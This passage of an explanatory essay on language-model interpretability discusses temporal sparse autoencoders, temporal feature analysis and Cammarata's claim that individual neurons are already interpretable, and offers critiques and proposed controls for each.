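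This study also gives part of a token path a clear meaning. Each new token should move the state along the count curve by roughly the token's length, and a line break should return it to the start. An angle measured in the full space would mix this movement with everything else that changes between tokens.

### Why an SAE ignores the order of tokens

An SAE's training loss adds up an error and a sparsity penalty for each token. Shuffling the tokens of every text would leave this sum unchanged. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express the same fact in terms of probability. Minimising a sum of separate penalties R(zₜ) amounts to assuming that the feature strengths zₜ at different tokens are independent:

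P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

It also amounts to assuming that the number of active features has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end. Lubana and colleagues show that hidden states violate both assumptions. Their intrinsic dimension rises as a text goes on, and up to 80% of the variance of a state lies in the space spanned by the 500 states before it. Some of that overlap is inevitable, since 500 random directions would cover about 22% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, whose states have 2,304 numbers.

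Despite this assumption, an SAE can still learn a feature for French text that is active at every token of a French document, if that gives the smallest error. But the loss does not reward persistence, so it does not favour a persistent feature over a series of short-lived ones that rebuild the states equally well.

### Separating the expected from the new

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each hidden state into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer forms the predictable part as a weighted average of the encoded states of earlier tokens. A standard SAE then describes what is left. The loss is

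‖xₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)‖² + λR(nₜ)

Here xₜ is the hidden state, pₜ and nₜ are the feature strengths for the predictable and novel parts, and D is a shared list of directions. Only the novel part has to be sparse, so the predictable part can use many features at once.

Calling the first part "predictable" overstates what the method does, because the current state helps choose the weights in the average. The method finds what the current state has in common with its past, which is easier than predicting the state before the token arrives.

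After training on a billion tokens of Gemma-2-2B's states, the method rebuilt them about as accurately as standard SAEs. Lubana and colleagues then separated the slow and fast changes in the states over a text and used CKA to compare each with the features. The table compares the two parts with a BatchTopK SAE, a standard type that limits the average number of active features. Tortuosity measures how much a path winds and is lower for straighter paths.

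| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Predictable part | Novel part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with slow changes | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| CKA with fast changes | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Variance explained, web text | 79% | 17% | 66% |
| Tortuosity in conversations | about 25–30 | about 2 | about 25–30 |

The split works as intended, but the standard SAE also captures some slow changes. In web text, the predictable part accounts for about 80% of the length of the rebuilt states but explains only 17% of their variance. A constant shared by all states would add length without explaining any variance, so much of the predictable part may be common to every text.

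Averaging over past tokens smooths a path whatever the model represents, as it did with the cumulative averages of reasoning steps, so the drop in tortuosity is less surprising than it looks. Lubana and colleagues connect this smoothness to temporal straightening and say their method recovers it without supervision. A useful control would measure the tortuosity of a plain running average of the same states.

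Averaging also complicates their test on stories. They had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, and found that the predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar within an event than across events. But tokens in the same event are usually closer together, so they share more of the preceding text. Comparing pairs at equal distances would separate the effect of events from the effect of distance.

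Another test used 50 sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, and 50 unambiguous versions like "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the subject and the verb differed greatly between the two versions for standard SAEs, but hardly at all for the predictable part. Lubana and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictable part reflects the correct parse. It could also mean that the predictable part is insensitive to the difference.

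The evidence is stronger for a random walk on a graph of unrelated words, similar to the grid experiments described earlier. The predictable part reproduced the graph's layout, but the SAEs did so only partially. Lubana and colleagues also replaced the representation of the walk's last word with that of another word on the graph. The model's next prediction changed as the graph required for four of nine words when they used the predictable part, and for none when they used the other representations. The success rate is modest, but this test shows an effect on the model's output.

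The method worked best in middle layers. At about 81% of Llama's depth, the predictable part no longer dominated, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard SAEs may suit deep layers better.

### Rewarding features that persist

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) make a smaller change. They reserve 20% of an SAE's features for high-level content, such as the topic, and the other 80% for low-level details, such as parts of speech. The high-level features are trained to rebuild each state as well as they can alone, and all the features are trained to rebuild it together, so the low-level features learn to supply what the high-level ones miss.

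An extra term in the loss compares the high-level features of neighbouring tokens. For text i in a batch, half of this term is

−ln [ exp(s(zₜⁱ, zₜ₋₁ⁱ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜⁱ, zₜ₋₁ʲ)) ]

where z is the list of high-level strengths, s is the cosine similarity, and j runs over all the texts in the batch. The other half reverses the comparison. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 to the token's own predecessor and 0.1 to the other text's gives a loss of 0.37. If the features were the same everywhere, the loss would be 0.69, so the SAE cannot reduce it by making every text look alike.

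The researchers trained these SAEs, each with 16,000 features and about 20 active per token, on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In a test on one text spliced from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the most active features changed at the boundaries between passages. In an SAE without the extra term, the most active features fluctuated from token to token.

The researchers also plotted the features for exam questions. The high-level features grouped tokens by question and by subject, while the low-level features grouped them by part of speech. Grouping by subject is better evidence than grouping by question, which is close to what the loss directly rewards. Training gave no signal that two questions shared a subject, and it pushed separate texts apart. According to the paper, probes confirmed the pattern in the plots, and the SAEs reconstructed the states about as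 well as existing SAEs do.

The extra term treats the two neighbours symmetrically, so reversing every text's sequence of hidden states would leave the loss unchanged. These features can capture what persists, but the loss does not reward them for representing the direction a text is moving. Temporal feature analysis does distinguish past from future, because its average uses only earlier tokens, but neither method rewards a feature for describing how a path turns.

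Both could still help explain why a path turns. Paths may straighten in the middle layers because slowly changing context makes neighbouring states more alike. To test this, researchers could remove the persistent features from the hidden states and measure the turning angles again. If the straightening disappeared, they could use the removed features to identify which information had caused it.

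### Are the neurons already legible?

All these methods assume that researchers must decompose a hidden state to understand it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that the network's own neurons are already good units of explanation. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers that an MLP computes. Earlier research suggested that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and superposition became the leading explanation.

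The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata later revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

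In language models, he explains mixed neurons through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually acquires related meanings during training. One neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". The blog thezvi quotes his preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B:

| Assessment | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
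| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons, but he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so the estimate depends much more on what counts as one meaning. thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

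Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The number of meanings a neuron appears to have depends on the definition. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, divides the texts that activate a neuron into groups with distinct meanings, and one version found about five groups per neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. It might split "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" into three meanings where Cammarata counts one.

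A flexible definition makes it easy to find a common theme afterwards. The blog Hyperdimensional gives the example of an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, which are all made in Italy. Researchers could check for this problem by combining the activity of two unrelated neurons and auditing the mixture in the same way. If many of these artificial mixtures also appeared to have one main job, the 90% would mean little. Researchers could also test whether a label predicts the neuron's activity on new text.

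Other critics doubt that labels would be enough. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, that under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is understood. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because knowing what activates a neuron is only a small part of knowing what the network does with it. Nanda also warns that a harmless-looking neuron could have a different role in combination with others.

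### What labelled neurons would add to a path

If Cammarata is right, the main benefit for the study of layer paths would be attribution. In a standard transformer, each neuron adds a fixed direction wᵢ to the hidden state, multiplied by its activity aᵢ. Leaving aside a constant, the MLP's part of a displacement is therefore

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

If every neuron had a reliable label, researchers could break the MLP's contribution to a sharp turn into named parts. This decomposition is exact, whereas an SAE's is approximate. Researchers could then switch off the neurons that seemed responsible and check whether the path still turned.

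A list of correct labels could still be hard to use. Suppose 2,500 neurons each add a vector of length 0.1, in unrelated directions. Together they move the state by about 5 units, but each contributes only a tiny fraction of the movement. The 2,500 labels would need a summary, and a good one might include the direction or curvature of the step.

Interpretable neurons would not remove superposition from the hidden states either. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but only 1,600 dimensions in each hidden state, or 192 neurons per dimension. Even if each neuron represented only one feature, the neurons' output directions would have to overlap. Researchers would still have to separate the overlapping contributions to learn what a hidden state contains.

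Single-purpose neurons would also be compatible with curved manifolds. One neuron could represent only Tuesday and another only Wednesday, but the calendar order depends on how their directions relate to those for the other days. The character-count features relate to their curve in the same way.

Labels for MLP neurons would also leave out the part of each displacement that comes from attention. Goodfire's Balsam expects researchers to study attention with a separate method that decomposes the weights, alongside subspace features for the residual stream and relatively direct study of the MLPs.
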